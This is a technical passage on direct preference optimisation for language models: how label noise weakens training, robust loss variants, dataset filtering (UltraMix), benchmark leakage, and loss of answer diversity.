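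At the start of training $m$ is 0, so the derivative is −½(1 − 2ε), compared with −½ for perfect labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the derivative is 60% as large as with perfect labels. A developer would then need roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many pairs to make the direction of the first updates equally clear.

Wrong labels cancel more of the training signal as the policy improves. When 20% of labels are wrong, 26% of the signal remains at a margin of 1, and none remains at a margin of 1.39. This happens because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels contradict the policy's ranking. At a true margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12β and a wrongly labelled one 0.88β, so the wrong labels have more total effect on the update than the correct ones.

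An error rate of this size is realistic. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each pair had one correct answer and the annotators erred independently, that would correspond to an error rate of about 16% each. Some of their disagreement must have been about taste, though, where there is no correct label.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as probably right but possibly wrong:

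$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

Here $m$ is the margin in favour of the response labelled as chosen. The formula is the same as the expected DPO loss above, but it applies to each pair, whether its label is right or wrong. This loss stops the policy from pushing any margin beyond a fixed value, 1.39 for ε = 0.2, but it doesn't restore the lost signal. It shrinks each pair's initial gradient to 60%, and the wrong labels cancel part of what is left, so only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the signal survives.

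*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced robust DPO for labels that flip at random at a known rate. Its loss subtracts the expected contribution of the wrong labels:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random label flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on perfect labels, so it restores the full training signal. But when ε is 0.2, the gradient from each label, including the wrong ones, starts out 1.67 times as large as in standard DPO. The loss also has no minimum on a pair with a fixed label, so training on the same pairs for too long can widen wrong margins without limit.

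The developer has to guess ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. A guess of 0.3 when the true rate is 0.1 would make the initial signal twice as strong as with perfect labels.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested these losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They flipped a share of the labels at random and set the noise rate in cDPO and rDPO to that share. They used a reward model to compare each policy's answers with those of a policy trained by DPO on the original labels, so a score of 50 means the two are equally good.

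| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

As the arithmetic predicts, rDPO recovered some of the lost performance and cDPO did worse than plain DPO. Other evidence is more favorable to cDPO. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that both methods slowed the decline on safety data with up to 30% of labels flipped, though neither stopped it. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), DPO and SimPO lost accuracy fastest as flips increased, while cDPO and rDPO were moderately robust. However, that experiment measured only how well policies ranked stored response pairs.

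The last two methods in the table handle each pair separately. PLC-DPO uses the policy's margin to treat a pair as partly correct, partly flipped and partly a tie. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives full weight to labels that match the policy's preference and less weight to those that strongly conflict with it. Neither method performed worse as the share of flipped labels rose.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO may have succeeded for reasons other than finding the wrong labels. PLC-DPO corrected flipped pairs no more than it corrected the others. RW-DPO targeted flipped pairs better, but it flagged less than a third of them, and at most half of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. Both methods also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues flipped no labels. Either UltraFeedback already contains many wrong labels, or giving less weight to the most contested pairs helps whether or not their labels are wrong. *Towards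 Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) favours the first explanation for a similar result with its own variant, Dr. DPO.

Losses such as rDPO handle random label errors better than biased ones. Afzali and colleagues flipped 5, 10 and 15% of labels so that clearly more harmful answers counted as chosen. The harmfulness score after rDPO rose from 3.38 at 5% to 3.60 at 10% and 3.96 at 15%. At 15%, rDPO did worse than DPO, which scored 3.67.

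There is also a limit to what any loss can detect. Luo and colleagues prove that even a test that knows the true margin $d$ of a pair misjudges whether its single label was flipped with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

if both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. For a pair on which people split 60 to 40, that is 40%. Further labels for the same pair are the obvious remedy. If three judges each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority errs about 10% of the time, and the initial DPO signal rises from 60% to 79%. Song's survey describes methods that combine different judges in this way or let them debate. Judges that share a bias make the same mistakes, however, so three models that all prefer long answers are little better than one.

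### Do reward models tolerate noise better?

Random label errors seem to do little harm to reward models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that flipping labels left their performance unchanged up to a point, but made them less confident. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer. With 20% random flips, that answer wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the labelled comparisons. The reward model still scores it higher, but the difference in reward falls from 2.2 to 1.0. With the same KL penalty, PPO would then move the policy less, which a developer can partly offset by reducing β, the penalty's weight.

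In principle, the same shrinkage happens in DPO, whose loss has the same form. But DPO trains the policy directly on the mislabeled pair, which can make a good answer less likely. This fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that training on Chatbot Arena votes harmed safety less under PPO than under DPO. Studies of random flips don't allow a direct comparison, because they report ranking accuracy for reward models and mostly win rates for DPO. However, a biased reward model exposes PPO to reward hacking.

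### Filtering an enlarged dataset

Another way to handle bad labels is to remove them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (ICLR 2026) examined five open DPO datasets. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rated each prompt's quality and difficulty and classified it by task, and the reward model FsfairX scored both responses in each pair. In the four datasets that were not purely about code, including UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's preference data, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs.

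The remaining labels may be correct, because FsfairX makes mistakes too. FsfairX is also a less independent check than the paper suggests, since its training data included UltraFeedback. But the disputed pairs seemed to do harm. When the researchers removed them and retrained two models on each of the five datasets, the average score over 14 benchmarks rose in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

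They then built their UltraMix mixture in four steps:

1. Keep a pair only if its prompt is rated good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and FsfairX scores the chosen response above the rejected one.
2. Drop the pairs whose chosen responses score in the lowest quarter of their dataset. For the code dataset, keep only the top fifth.
3. Where a prompt occurs more than once, keep the pair with the highest-scoring chosen response. This leaves 170,000 pairs.
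4. Add about 17,000 pairs, mainly mathematics and code, and then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality but high-scoring chosen responses.

The resulting dataset has 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from Tülu 3's data, and is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

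| Benchmark | Before DPO | Tülu 3's data | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.8 | 63.3 |
| BBH | 38.59 | 40.46 | 44.96 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| MATH | 12.1 | 22.7 | 23.6 |
| IFEval | 72.5 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 57.9 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 60.4 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| Average of all 14 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 56.0 |

UltraMix scored higher on every benchmark except HellaSwag, where the two tied. It also had the best average for the seven other models tested, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose average rose from 59.6 to 62.1.

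Filtering explains little of this lead for Llama. The Llama model scored 54.2 with the 170,000 pairs left after the third step, 0.2 points above its score with Tülu 3's data. Adding 20,000 pairs afterwards raised the score by another 1.9 points, 0.7 of which came with the last 3,000 pairs. For Qwen, the filtered set was already 0.9 points ahead. The filters had removed useful examples of some tasks, and putting them back helped Llama more than removing doubtful pairs did. The tables don't report variation across random seeds, so the exact contribution of the last step is uncertain.

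Filtering the combined datasets by a single criterion did worse than using Tülu 3's data unfiltered. The Llama average was 51.7 when the researchers selected only by agreement with FsfairX and 53.3 when only by prompt quality. This is puzzling because removing disputed pairs had improved each dataset separately. The balance of tasks and sources in the combined set may be the reason.

A wide reward gap was a poor criterion for choosing training pairs. On HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled dataset, keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest gaps lowered the average score by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Removing only the pairs that were in the wrong order according to FsfairX raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the widest gaps probably also discarded more data, so part of its disadvantage may come from the smaller training set.

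### Test questions in the training data

UltraMix gained most on TruthfulQA, which is one of the sources of UltraFeedback's prompts. A model trained on UltraFeedback may therefore have seen test questions together with a preferred answer. UltraMix draws on UltraFeedback, and its published recipe removes duplicate prompts but has no step for removing benchmark questions.

Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole gain. DPO on UltraFeedback alone raised the Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 50.3. DPO on the code dataset, which contains only programming tasks, raised it to 56.2, so the score can evidently rise a lot without leaked questions. Without TruthfulQA in the average, UltraMix still leads Tülu 3's data by 1.7 points.

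Leaked benchmark questions are harder to find in synthetic prompts. Lambert and colleagues' search for shared sequences of eight tokens catches copied questions, but it misses those a language model has reworded, such as "Why is the sky blue during the day?" rewritten as "What gives the daytime sky its colour?" Removing benchmark questions from the seed prompts before rewriting them is safer. A second test on newly collected questions, like the August version of MixEval-Hard that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, gives some protection against leaks that remain.

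### Less varied answers

Preference training can also narrow the range of what a model writes, a problem known as mode collapse. Suppose the reference model explains why the sky is blue equally often through a comparison and through a story, and that a judge prefers the comparison 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward difference of 0.2. The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β multiplies the odds of using the comparison by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With β = 0.1 that is a factor of 7.4, so the policy would use the comparison 88% of the time. With β = 0.05 it would do so 98% of the time, nearly eliminating the story even though the judge prefers it 45% of the time.

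Adding more pairs from the same judge doesn't correct this, because they reflect the same slight preference. Song's survey cites studies by Kirk and colleagues and by Murthy and colleagues that found reduced diversity after alignment, and lists several remedies. Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several plausible answers with their probabilities, which brings less common ones into the data. DivPO favours good but rare responses when selecting pairs. Other methods change the training objective to reward novelty or give unusual answers more weight.

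Benchmarks that take one answer per prompt, such as AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, can't detect a loss of variety in a model's answers to the same prompt. To measure it, a developer has to sample several answers to each prompt in an open-ended set, before and after training, and compare how much the answers to each prompt vary.
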